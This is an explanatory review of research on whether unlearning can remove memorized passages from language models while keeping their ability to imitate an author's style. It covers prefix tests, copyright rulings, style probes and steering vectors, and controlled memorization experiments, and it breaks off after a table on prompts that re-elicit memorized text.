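# Can unlearning remove memorized text from an AI model and keep its knowledge of style?

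## What counts as memorized text, what counts as style, and what removal would require

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Much of the interest in it comes from copyright, because the text used to train generative models includes novels, journalism and song lyrics. A model can learn both to reproduce an author's text and to imitate the author's style. Verbatim memorization is the ability to output a long passage of training data word for word, or nearly so. Style consists of the patterns of wording, syntax, rhythm and narrative voice that recur across an author's or a genre's works, and a model that has learned them can apply them to new content. A publisher who objects to a chatbot reciting a novel may have no legal claim against one that only writes like the novelist, and a developer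 who has to stop the recitation will usually want to keep the ability to imitate style.

Whether a developer can remove memorized text and keep the model's knowledge of style depends on how the model implements the two abilities. They are separable if some change to the model removes the recitation and leaves the style intact, and entangled if both rely on the same weights or computations, so that removing one damages the other.

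### How a model writes, and how it recites

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. It also produces intermediate results, called activations, which it computes anew for each text. In training, a program feeds the model real text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

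None of this leaves behind a file of books. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe the weights as a store of statistical relationships, which for a memorized work are strong enough that the model could generate the work again. How strong they have to be follows from the arithmetic. If $x$ is the text so far and $y$ a continuation of $T$ tokens, then

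$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a passage. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, which is high for unfamiliar fiction, has about one chance in a quadrillion of producing one particular 50-token continuation. The chance rises to about one in 200 at 0.9 per token and to 60 percent at 0.99.

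In the prefix test, the tester gives the model the opening words of a passage from its training data (often 50 tokens) and compares the output with the true continuation. The test is convincing because a match over dozens of tokens is almost never luck. But a model can also match a predictable continuation, such as a list of months or legal boilerplate, without having memorized the passage, so a careful tester runs the same test on comparable passages written after the model's training ended. To catch near-verbatim copying as well, testers count the edits between the two texts or the runs of words they share, instead of requiring an exact match.

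Getting a model to reproduce a passage is strong evidence that it memorized the passage, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that it didn't, since another prompt may still work. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, recount how Cooper and colleagues used carefully constructed prompts to make Meta's Llama 3.1 reproduce whole chapters of *Harry Potter* almost word for word. With elaborate prompts, however, the output may come from the prompt rather than from what the model memorized. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, credit Schwarzschild and colleagues with one answer to this problem, which is to call a string memorized only if a prompt significantly shorter than the string can elicit it.

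### Three layers of one page

The second paragraph of Charles Dickens's *Bleak House* (1853) begins "Fog everywhere. Fog up the river, where it flows among green aits and meadows". (An ait is a small island in the Thames.) A model might reproduce three layers of the page around this passage.

A prefix test measures whether a model has memorized exact wording. If a model is given the sentence as far as "among" and continues with "green aits and meadows" and then Dickens's next several lines, it has memorized the passage.

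Non-literal content is the characters, plot, scenes and facts of a work, reproduced in other words. For example, Dickens's *Bleak House* opens on a foggy November afternoon in London, where the Lord High Chancellor is hearing Jarndyce and Jarndyce, a dispute over a will that has gone on so long that many of the people involved have died. That summary copies no sentence from the novel but conveys a good deal of its setting and plot.

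Style is what would stay the same if the subject changed. The passage omits main verbs, starts clause after clause with the same noun, and narrows from a wide view of the river to the bowl of one skipper's pipe. New sentences can use this style without containing anything that happens in *Bleak House*: "Dust everywhere. Dust on the ledgers, where the clerks had given up reading them; dust in the lift, which had not run since Easter." Scharrenberg and Sun make nearly the same distinction, scoring writing style and narrative voice separately from character, plot, scene and world-building.

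The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the example suggests. For example, Mr Jarndyce says the wind is in the east whenever something upsets him. This catchphrase is far too short for a prefix test to show that a model memorized it. It works as a fact about a character, so it counts as non-literal content unless it appears in a longer recitation.

Sentence templates, like the one in the dust pastiche, are harder to classify. "X everywhere. X up the this, where it does that" comes from a single paragraph, and a model could fill in the slots because it has memorized that paragraph. The definition of style helps here because it covers only regularities that recur across works. Dickens piles up parallel clauses in many books, so that habit counts as style. A close copy of this one paragraph's frame is nearer to recall, even with every noun replaced.

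An invented name such as "Jarndyce" is non-literal content. No model would guess that exact string, but producing it shows only that the training data mentioned the book somewhere. Dickens's way of inventing names is style. He names a frozen aristocratic family in the novel Dedlock, and a model that names a new character Lady Torpor has learned this method without copying a name.

Famous opening lines are nearly useless for testing whether a removal worked. A model could complete "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" without having been trained on *A Tale of Two Cities*, because the exact wording also appears in many essays, headlines and books of quotations. Obscure passages from the middle of a book are much better tests.

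### Why the border matters in law

Copyright protects the expression in a work but generally not its style. Exact wording is therefore the clearest basis for a claim. Non-literal content falls in between, since a detailed plot or character can count as expression. Scharrenberg and Sun read European law more broadly. In their view, infringement depends on substantial similarity, which can extend to stylistic choices. They are data scientists, and they say that legal experts would have to validate any link between their similarity scores and infringement. But if courts took their view, removing verbatim recall would solve only part of a developer's problem.

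Courts also disagree on whether the weights themselves contain copies. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music collecting society, against OpenAI. It held that memorizing song lyrics in a model and delivering them to a user are both acts of reproduction, and that the text and data mining exception does not cover training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). According to the law firm CMS, the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values across many parameters. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), which also covers GEMA's second win in Munich, on 31 July, against the music generator Suno.

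The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion do not store Getty's pictures and so are not an infringing copy. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for the EU, but it may not do so in its first generative AI case, *Like Company v. Google*. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November to declare the questions about training inadmissible, but added a partly provisional analysis that such training does involve acts of reproduction.

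American courts have approached the matter through fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training on books was fair use on the facts before them. Recitation played little part in either result. The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not claim that the model's outputs infringed, and in *Kadrey* nobody could get the model to produce more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books. A New York judge is now considering the same question in the consolidated suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, as Sag explains in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. On the narrower question of whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work, Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to say yes only where the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley used to represent the defendants in some of these cases,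 including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.) On that view, the result of something like a prefix test could decide whether a model is a copy.

### What removal would mean

According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model but still held them responsible for preventing further infringement. Unlearning research addresses that difficulty. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Researchers judge the result against the retrained model, which is the model the developer would have got by training from scratch without the forget set.

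Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this as a distance. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of outputs from the retrained model and $p_u$ that of the unlearned one. Unlearning looks for

$$p_u=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} D(p,\,p^*),$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the chosen method can reach. Ren and colleagues draw two demands from the formula: the unlearned model should give away as little as possible about the forget set, and it should keep everything else. With books the two can conflict. A model retrained without *A Tale of Two Cities* would still complete the famous opening, so an unlearned model that fails to complete it has moved away from the standard.

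The choice of forget set matters even more for style. If the forget set is *Bleak House* alone, the retain set still contains *David Copperfield*, *Little Dorrit* and Dickens's other books, plus reviews and a century and a half of imitations. The retrained model would imitate Dickens passably, so an unlearned model that can't has lost too much. If the forget set is everything Dickens wrote, the retrained model could learn his style only from critics, parodists and scattered quotations. Some loss of style is then correct, but nobody can say how much without training that model. Emily Brontë published only one novel, so removing the book is nearly the same as removing the author.

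A method could therefore show that memorized text and style can be separated and still fail to match a model retrained without the text. If it removed every line of Dickens that a model could recite but left the model's ability to imitate his style fully intact, the model would retain more of Dickens than one retrained without his work could have learned.

The formula also falls short because it compares only outputs. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to eliminate the model's internal trace of the data from methods that accept the trace and only restrict the outputs. An extra instruction in the prompt can bring the outputs close to $p^*$ without changing any weights. That might satisfy a court that asks how easily users can extract a work, but it seems less likely to satisfy one that treats the weights as the copy. Ren and colleagues also cite findings that many methods meant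 to remove knowledge may only suppress it in practice.

### Two hypotheses about where the passages are

The separate-storage hypothesis holds that memorized passages are stored in parts of the model that style does not use. If so, finding and deleting those parts would stop recitation without changing style or general ability. Further training on other text should not bring the passages back, because nothing of them would remain. Damaging the parts that produce style should leave recitation intact.

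Under the reconstruction hypothesis, the model rebuilds a passage from general language ability plus a few stored cues. In the fog sentence, "river" is a fair guess after "Fog up the" in a book about London, and "meadows" is easy to guess a little after "green", but "aits" is not, so the model needs a cue for "aits" and not much else. If this is right, passages typical of their author should need fewer cues than odd ones, and mistakes in recitation should be plausible substitutes ("green fields and meadows"). Damage to general ability or to knowledge of style should also harm recitation. Removing the cues would easily stop recitation, but a little further training might restore it, since most of what produced the passage would still be in place.

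Under both hypotheses, therefore, a well-targeted edit could stop the model from reciting the text and leave its knowledge of style intact immediately afterwards. That result would be useful to a developer, but it would be weak evidence for either hypothesis over the other. The model's behaviour after further training is much more informative.

Some evidence on how memories form suggests that models reconstruct passages from shared parts. Gan and colleagues describe work by Shilov and colleagues on "mosaic memory", in which models piece a memory together from partly overlapping sequences in the training data, without needing exact repeats. However, this evidence concerns which texts produce a memory and does not show where in the weights the memory is stored. Storage may also differ between passages. For example, a software licence that appears a million times in the data could have its own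 storage while a page of *Bleak House* does not.

### What a full test has to measure

A test that could settle the matter needs four measurements.

| Ability | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Prefix tests on many passages, with varied prompts and repeated sampling | Famous lines that other texts quote |
| Non-literal content | Questions about plot, characters and scenes | Reviews and summaries in the retain set |
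| Style on new prompts | Requests for the author's manner on subjects the author never treated, with readers or a trained classifier as judge | Names and catchphrases that give the author away |
| General ability | Standard question sets, and perplexity (how poorly the model predicts a text; lower is better) on unrelated writing | Averages that hide damage to one genre |

The tester takes each measurement before the removal, right after it, and again after further training. The last round checks for relearning, the return of removed content when an unlearned model trains on more data. Benign relearning, where the new data does not contain the removed content, is the more informative case, because a model that reproduces *Bleak House* after training on the novel itself may simply have learned it again. If the developer can afford a retrained model, giving it the same extra training shows how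 much of the return is new learning.

Non-literal content matters here because a model can stop reciting a book and still reproduce what is in it. Scharrenberg and Sun cite a finding by Jia and colleagues that standard metrics overestimate forgetting, since a model can pass tests on the forget set and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction. Scharrenberg and Sun also point out that unlearning benchmarks mainly test verbatim recall and do not measure what happens to style.

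## How language models represent writing style: probes, steering and neuron removal

A developer who wants to remove memorized passages but keep style would want to know how the model represents style. Researchers have studied this by training probes (small classifiers that predict style from activations), adding vectors to the activations to see whether the writing changes, and switching off neurons to see what the model loses. Nearly all of these studies measured style but not verbatim recall, so any conclusion drawn from them about memorized passages is an inference.

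The models discussed below pass each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer produces an activation for the token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input.

### Reading style with a probe

A linear probe predicts something about a text, such as whether a particular person wrote it, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's activation at one layer. Researchers fit the probe on some texts and test it on others, without changing the language model. If the probe predicts well, the activations at that layer contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

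In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's Llama 2 to distinguish text a user had written, such as a headline or a tweet, from text GPT-3.5 wrote for the same input. The probes scored above 0.85 at every layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes each user's style at every layer. But every negative example was machine-written, so the probes could have scored just as well by recognizing GPT-3.5's writing. Testing the probes on one user's writing against another's would have distinguished between the two explanations.

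*Represented but misread* (2026) used stronger controls for its authorship probe. It held out whole groups of related texts, repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, and compared the probe with classifiers that saw only letter sequences, word counts and punctuation. If those simple classifiers do as well as the probe, the probe has found only what is already on the surface of the text.

A model might also identify a sentence's author because it recognizes the sentence. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, faced this problem when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL (trained them further on a narrow task) to name the author of excerpts of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors. They kept one novel per author out of the fine-tuning. On those novels, both models named the right author roughly one time in four, about 6.5 times better than chance.

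Hicke and Mimno then asked the original models, before fine-tuning, who wrote each excerpt. Llama named the right author for 33 percent of all excerpts and 88 percent of those by Dickens. Flan-T5 got only one excerpt right. Hicke and Mimno take Llama's success as a sign of memorization, because they doubt that a model without fine-tuning has a stylistic profile of every author in the set. Their doubt is least justified for Dickens, whose style is about as famous as his text. They didn't ask Llama to continue the sentences, so the 88 percent could reflect memorized wording, character names or style.

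The Flan-T5 result is easier to interpret because the model showed almost no sign of knowing these books in advance. It learned to attribute sentences from novels outside its fine-tuning data, and hiding the proper nouns lowered its accuracy by only about 4 percent. Shuffling the word order lowered accuracy far more, to below that of a classifier that only counts words. Flan-T5 seems to have learned something about how these authors build sentences without first memorizing their books, though recognizing a style is easier than writing in it.

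A model may not use all the information that a probe can read from it. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of one encoder, a type of model that turns text into vectors for comparison and doesn't generate text. All three were trained on the same scholarly papers to judge whether two passages share an author. One version averages the activations of all the tokens before comparing two passages, while the others match single tokens or pairs of tokens. Probes could read word length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" equally well from all three versions, and from an encoder that had never been trained on authorship. Yet the matching versions found almost half of the right passages in their top 20 results, compared with 12 percent for the averaging version.

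Kulumba and colleagues used patching to find where authorship starts to affect the result. They ran the encoder on a passage by the wrong author, replaced its activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right author, and checked whether the encoder now ranked the passages correctly. The patch began to work reliably at layer 10 in the averaging version and at layers 15 and 16 in the matching versions. The exact layer numbers warrant some caution because the patch presumably replaced only some of the activations at each layer. Replacing every token's activation would make all later layers match the other passage, so the patch would work at any depth. If the general pattern is right, style isn't located in a single layer. The depth at which it matters depends on how the rest of the system uses it, so a developer who shielded the layers where a probe detects style best might shield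 the wrong ones.

### Steering with a style vector

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the writing. The usual recipe starts from two sets of texts, one in the target style and one for contrast. A researcher runs both through the model, averages the activations at some layer $\ell$ and subtracts:

$$v^{(\ell)}=\bar a^{(\ell)}_{\text{target}}-\bar a^{(\ell)}_{\text{contrast}}.$$

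While the model writes, a program adds the result to its activations at that layer, scaled by a strength $\lambda$:

$$\hat a^{(\ell)}=a^{(\ell)}+\lambda\,v^{(\ell)}.$$

Suppose each activation had only three numbers. If activations average (3, 1, 6) over passages by Dickens and (1, 2, 1) over passages by other novelists, the steering vector is the difference, (2, −1, 5). At a strength of 0.5, the program adds (1, −0.5, 2.5) to a token's activation without changing the model's weights. An activation of (0, 2, 1) becomes (1, 1.5, 3.5) before it reaches the next layer.

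Readers notice the effect of steering, at least when "style" means emotional tone, which is much simpler than an author's manner. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, built vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and asked 190 people to rate the resulting texts from 0 to 7. The average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, 0.35, and the rating for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Steering didn't change the rating for surprise. The texts became harder to understand as the strength increased, and the researchers recommend a strength of about 0.15.

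Averages like these can hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of prompting for the texts used to make a steering vector. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. A single vector may therefore work poorly for an author who differs from other writers in many unrelated habits.

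### The topic inside the vector

Different authors tend to write about different subjects, so the subtraction above captures differences in subject as well as style. In the three-number example, suppose the third number rises whenever a text is about law courts. Dickens's passages mention lawyers often and the other novelists' don't, so the largest part of the "Dickens" vector represents law courts. Adding that vector would make the model write a lot about lawyers, and an automatic judge might well rate the output as sounding like Dickens.

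One remedy is to compare the Dickens scenes with a neutral retelling of them. If the retelling averages (1, 2, 6), subtracting that from (3, 1, 6) gives (2, −1, 0), and the law-court component cancels out.

Zhang and colleagues had already built their vectors this way, subtracting GPT-3.5's answer to an input from the user's own. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a similar contrast to remove shared content. The subtraction removes only some of the content when the two answers make different points, as a person's and a chatbot's often do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one user's vector lay closest to tokens such as a colon, "for" and "ips" (the end of "Tips"). Those tokens reflect a habit of writing headlines like "Tips for ...", which is partly style and partly a preference for advice columns.

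Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, controlled the content more tightly. They used abstracts of machine-learning papers by 203 authors. For each of three sample papers, Qwen3-4B wrote a neutral abstract from a bullet-point outline, and the researchers subtracted the model's activations on that abstract from its activations on the author's real one. They then steered the model as it wrote an abstract for another paper by the same author, and tested whether a classifier could identify the author.

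The classifier depended heavily on topic. It matched 53.2 percent of the real abstracts to the correct author, but it also did so for 31.0 percent of abstracts that the model had written with no information about the author. Random guessing would get 0.5 percent. Any effect of style therefore has to appear as an accuracy between 31.0 and 53.2 percent.

In that range, the same-content contrast did slightly better than the older method of contrasting one author with all the others. It scored 36.0 percent against 34.0 when Popp and colleagues steered layers 18 to 20, and 35.0 against 31.0 at layers 20 to 22. With 203 abstracts, the gaps are four and eight abstracts. In the final test, at a somewhat lower strength, steering reached 34.5 percent, seven abstracts more than the model scored with no author information. The remedy makes sense in principle, and its measured benefit so far is small.

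*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) shows more clearly that the choice of contrast matters, although it studies preferences, not style. Jumle turned the sentence "I can't stand jazz music" into a vector and added it in a later conversation. When the contrast was a sentence from a jazz fan, the topic cancelled out and the attitude remained, so the model steered away from jazz. When the contrast was a set of complaints about rock, classical and other music, the attitude cancelled out and the topic of jazz remained, so the model recommended jazz.

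By the same logic, subtracting machine-written text from an author's text leaves in the vector whatever distinguishes human writing from machine writing. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this and that their gains could come from a general shift toward human-sounding abstracts. In a test more relevant to style, they took a model fine-tuned to imitate authors from sample abstracts and had it write up a different author's paper in the target author's style. The classifier named the target author 0.3 percent of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the model failed to carry the style to a new subject or the classifier failed to recognize it there. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because style, as defined at the start, has to work on new content.

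Popp and colleagues also trained a small network to predict a steering vector directly from three abstracts. Its vectors scored 35.0 percent, one abstract better than the vectors from subtraction, but the two kinds were almost at right angles to each other, meaning they overlapped very little. More than one direction can therefore steer style, and an edit that avoided damaging one could still damage another that the model relies on more.

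### Several dimensions of authorship at once

A single vector for an author's style combines word choice, rhythm, tone and point of view. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) tried to separate these aspects. They had a language model rewrite a sample of someone's writing to reverse one aspect at a time, for instance by making figurative language literal, and computed a separate vector for each aspect.

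The rewriting isolated some aspects much better than others. GPT-4.1 judged that tone changed more than any other aspect in 94 percent of the rewrites meant to change tone, but that structure did so in only 26 percent of those meant to change structure. It is hard to reorganize an argument without also changing its sentences.

All the aspect vectors turned out to share a large common part. Once the researchers removed it, 60 percent of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, so a plain average would cancel some of the detail. To check whether that detail mattered, they steered with

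$$v(\mu)=u+\mu\,r,$$

where $u$ is the common part, $r$ combines what is specific to each aspect, and $\mu$ sets how much of it to include. On an automatic measure of similarity to the target style, the common part alone scored 0.267. Reversing the specific part ($\mu=-1$) lowered the score to 0.153, and amplifying it ($\mu=1.5$) raised it to 0.359. The specific part on its own was worse than useless, with a negative score.

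So steering can reproduce more than one dimension of a person's style at once. On Reddit posts, human judges preferred the combined vectors to TinyStyler, a small model trained for style transfer, in 61.6 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. It is less clear what the common part represents. Tran and colleagues call it an authorship backbone, but concede that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites, which raises the human-versus-machine problem again.

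They also measured copying. When they told Qwen3-4B to imitate a sample, the output overlapped heavily with the sample's wording (0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1). With steering instead, the overlap was 0.04. This is a small example of a model reproducing a style without copying the words, but the researchers supplied the sample themselves and didn't test whether the model recited anything from its training data.

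### Switching off neurons

A vector that steers style shows that the model represents style in its activations. It doesn't show which weights are responsible, because the activation at a layer depends on all the weights before it. The same weights could help produce both an author's rhythm and a memorized page, and steering would work just as well. Removing neurons tests the role of weights more directly. A neuron is one of the several thousand intermediate values that a layer computes, and setting it to zero has the same effect as deleting the weights that lead out of it.

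In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 Medium that responded differently to Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and an imitation by GPT-4. In the last eight layers, 27,122 of 32,768 neurons (83 percent) showed a statistically significant difference. A test that selects so many neurons does little to narrow the search. The text chunks also overlapped, which makes statistical significance easier to reach.

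Removing the neurons that differed most had erratic effects. Output quality, judged by surface measures such as word length and punctuation, fell by 13 percent when Enkhbayar removed one neuron. It rose by 26 percent, from 0.793 to 0.997, with 50 neurons removed from the same layer, and fell by 21 percent with neurons removed across four layers. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons which respond to literary prose may not be the ones that produce it. That is plausible and fits the gap between availability and use that Kulumba and colleagues found in encoders, but noise would explain the results about as well. The study used only three prompts, and its reported effect sizes are inconsistent, with the largest given as 1.4 in the abstract and 3.12 in the tables.

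The prompts are a further problem, because Enkhbayar took them from "Bartleby" itself. Given the story's opening words, the unmodified GPT-2 completed Melville's sentence almost word for word, including the phrase "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men", so it was partly reciting. Recited text would score as well as new prose in Melville's style on a measure based on word length and punctuation. The two steered samples that Enkhbayar prints differ more from the original sentence, but the study didn't measure recall, and two samples are too few to show a trend.

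### Does steering toward an author bring back the author's text?

None of the studies above answers this, because none steered a model toward an author and then counted how much of that author's published text it recited. The closest experiments steer models away from recitation. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Google's Gemma for the first lines of 40 well-known novels while adding vectors to its activations. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features. They chose the features at random. With the vectors added, the model's answers matched the real openings less closely, and it could still paraphrase news sentences almost as well.

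Because the features were random, this mainly shows that steering in an arbitrary direction can disrupt recitation. Paraphrasing news is also a weak test of whether Gemma could still write like Jane Austen, and famous openings are a poor test of removal. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) likewise compares ways of steering to reduce verbatim reproduction. Separate work runs direct causal tests on memorized passages.

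A style vector is unlikely to contain a passage, because it pushes the model the same way throughout a sentence and so can't supply different words at different points. Jumle stored simple facts, such as the name of a user's dog, as vectors. The model used these facts properly in at most 15 percent of later replies, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the fact was in the prompt. When the vectors were applied more strongly, the model mostly repeated the dog's name.

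A steering vector for an author's style could help a model recite a passage already stored in its weights by making the correct tokens more likely. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.90 to 0.95 would make a 50-token recitation about 15 times as likely. A researcher could test for this effect by running prefix tests on obscure passages of Dickens at several steering strengths, with another author's vector and a random vector of the same size as controls. If the model reconstructs passages partly from its knowledge of style, adding the Dickens vector should raise recall of Dickens more than adding the controls does, and subtracting it should lower recall more. If the passages are stored separately from style, the choice of author should make little difference. A first test with GPT-2 and "Bartleby" would take little compute.

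## How models reproduce memorized passages: controlled training and causal tests

When a model recites a passage, it is hard to tell whether it stored the passage or rebuilt it, because the output is the same either way. One solution is to compare the model with a near-identical one that never trained on the passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained such pairs in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, and their experiments are still the best evidence for the reconstruction hypothesis. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training).

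### Planting passages in the training data

Huang and colleagues continued training one checkpoint twice on the same data, except that in one run they replaced a few texts with new passages, repeated at a fixed interval. This produced a control model and an exposed model. The new passages made up less than 0.04 percent of the data, so the two models should differ in little else.

The researchers took 100 passages of 256 tokens each from material published after Pythia's training data ended, including news, Wikipedia articles, code and quotations from novels. They prompted the models with excerpts of 8 to 64 tokens, had them always generate the most probable next token, and recorded the longest stretch that a model reproduced correctly.

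A single exposure was far from enough for a model to memorize a passage. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced at most about 12 tokens when it trained on 128 texts at a time. Pythia does appear to recite some passages that occur only once or twice in its original training data. Huang and colleagues read these passages and found that most followed a template, varied a text that exists elsewhere, or continued a pattern such as a number series. Checkpoints saved before a passage appeared in training could often already produce it or something very close.

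Models that were better at predicting text in general also memorized more. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the planted passages than earlier ones did, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized more from 20 exposures than one with 160 million did from 40.

The researchers also planted each passage with its tokens in random order, which keeps the vocabulary but removes nearly everything a model could predict. Five of the six checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the natural text than of the shuffled text. Order should make little difference if a model simply stores strings of tokens, so general language ability seems to contribute to memorization. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models memorized some of the shuffled text too, and the gap narrowed when the passages appeared five times as often. With enough repetition, a model can apparently store text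 that it has no way of predicting.

### Which words depend on the prompt

To find which tokens of a recitation depend on the prompt, Huang and colleagues used activation patching, as Kulumba and colleagues did with encoders. They had an exposed model predict a token from a memorized passage, replaced the model's activation at one prompt token and one layer with an activation from unrelated text, and checked whether the prediction changed. They repeated this for every prompt token and layer.

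Many tokens in the recitation depended on nearby words rather than on the prompt in this way, much as grammar would suggest. For example, an object depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket on the opening one. In text with no clear structure, the tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially its rarer words. The researchers conclude that the model memorizes information about some tokens and fills in the rest as it would in any other text. One weakness of the method is that it replaces only one state at a time. If two words in the prompt could each trigger the next token, replacing either one alone would change nothing, and the token would wrongly seem independent of the prompt.

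Where tokens did depend on the prompt, the effect often lasted into the middle layers, which represent something more abstract than exact words. The prompt therefore doesn't have to match the original exactly for the model to reproduce the passage. Pythia 6.9B completed the opening sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly even when the researchers changed the Dursleys to the Weasleys and had them "residing at" their address. When they changed the name to Kingsley, the model instead wrote that the couple were the proud parents of a baby boy.

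*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* supports the idea that some tokens matter much more than others. It compares the probability a model gives each token with the probability from a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of the positions accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total gain over the reference model. In the fog sentence from *Bleak House*, "aits" would probably be at one of those positions. The rest of the gain was spread widely, however, with at least a small increase at 47 to 94 percent of positions.

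### Running the control model on borrowed states

Patching also works between the control model and the exposed model, because both started from the same checkpoint and so their internal states are still compatible. Huang and colleagues gave both models a prompt that starts a recitation, copied states from the exposed model into the control model, and checked whether the control model then produced the memorized token. They used the 160-million-parameter Pythia and about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized passages.

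The control model predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly without any help. The share was probably higher for natural text, because the sample also included shuffled passages.

For the remaining tokens, the researchers tested the two main parts of each layer. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward block, or MLP, which contains the layer's neurons, then transforms the result. To see how much of an MLP's work the control model could do itself, they calculated

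$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}.$$

$p_{\text{out}}$ is the success rate when the control model receives the exposed model's output from that block. For $p_{\text{in}}$, the control model receives only the exposed model's input to the block and computes the output with its own weights. For $p_{\text{none}}$, it receives neither. If the rates were 30, 22 and 10 percent, $R$ would be 12/20, or 0.6. The control model's own block, which was never trained on the passage, would then produce 60 percent of the improvement gained from the exposed model's output.

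$R$ was above 0.5 in most layers for both attention and MLPs, so more than half of the successful interventions still worked with the control model's own components. $R$ fell to about 0.3 in a few low layers (the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4), where Huang and colleagues think the model probably stores information about the passages.

When given states from the exposed model's last layer, the control model produced the next memorized token 85 percent of the time, but its chance of producing four in a row was close to zero. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that no single state contains the whole passage. The missing information could also be in the exposed model's weights, which the model must use again at every token, and that would be compatible with separate storage.

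Another of their experiments supports reconstruction more directly. They froze the attention heads so only the MLPs could learn from the planted passages. With frequent repetition, the model still memorized about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80 percent of what it memorized when every weight was trainable. Training only the attention heads wasn't enough, though they contain half as many weights as the MLPs. Attention learned from ordinary text was therefore enough to recite new text, but the MLPs had to store something about the passage.

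Patching and steering share a limit because an effect on activations doesn't show which weights are responsible, as *Weight Patching* (2026) notes. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier findings that patching results can change substantially with the choice of metric and method.

### Prompts that bring the text back

If a model rebuilds a passage from abstract cues, many different prompts should be able to trigger it. Huang and colleagues used this idea to test three removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They chose passages from which the model reproduces 50 tokens verbatim after a 50-token prompt. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the passage a lower probability. Sparse fine-tuning does the same but changes only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients, which are the weights where a small change would most affect that probability.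 Neuron pruning switches off 0.1 percent of the neurons.

After each removal, they tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt. Some variants dropped the prompt's opening words, some continued up to 20 tokens into the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one. For each prompt, they counted only the variant that led the model to reproduce the most memorized tokens in a row. The table gives the average of these counts.

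| Removal method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

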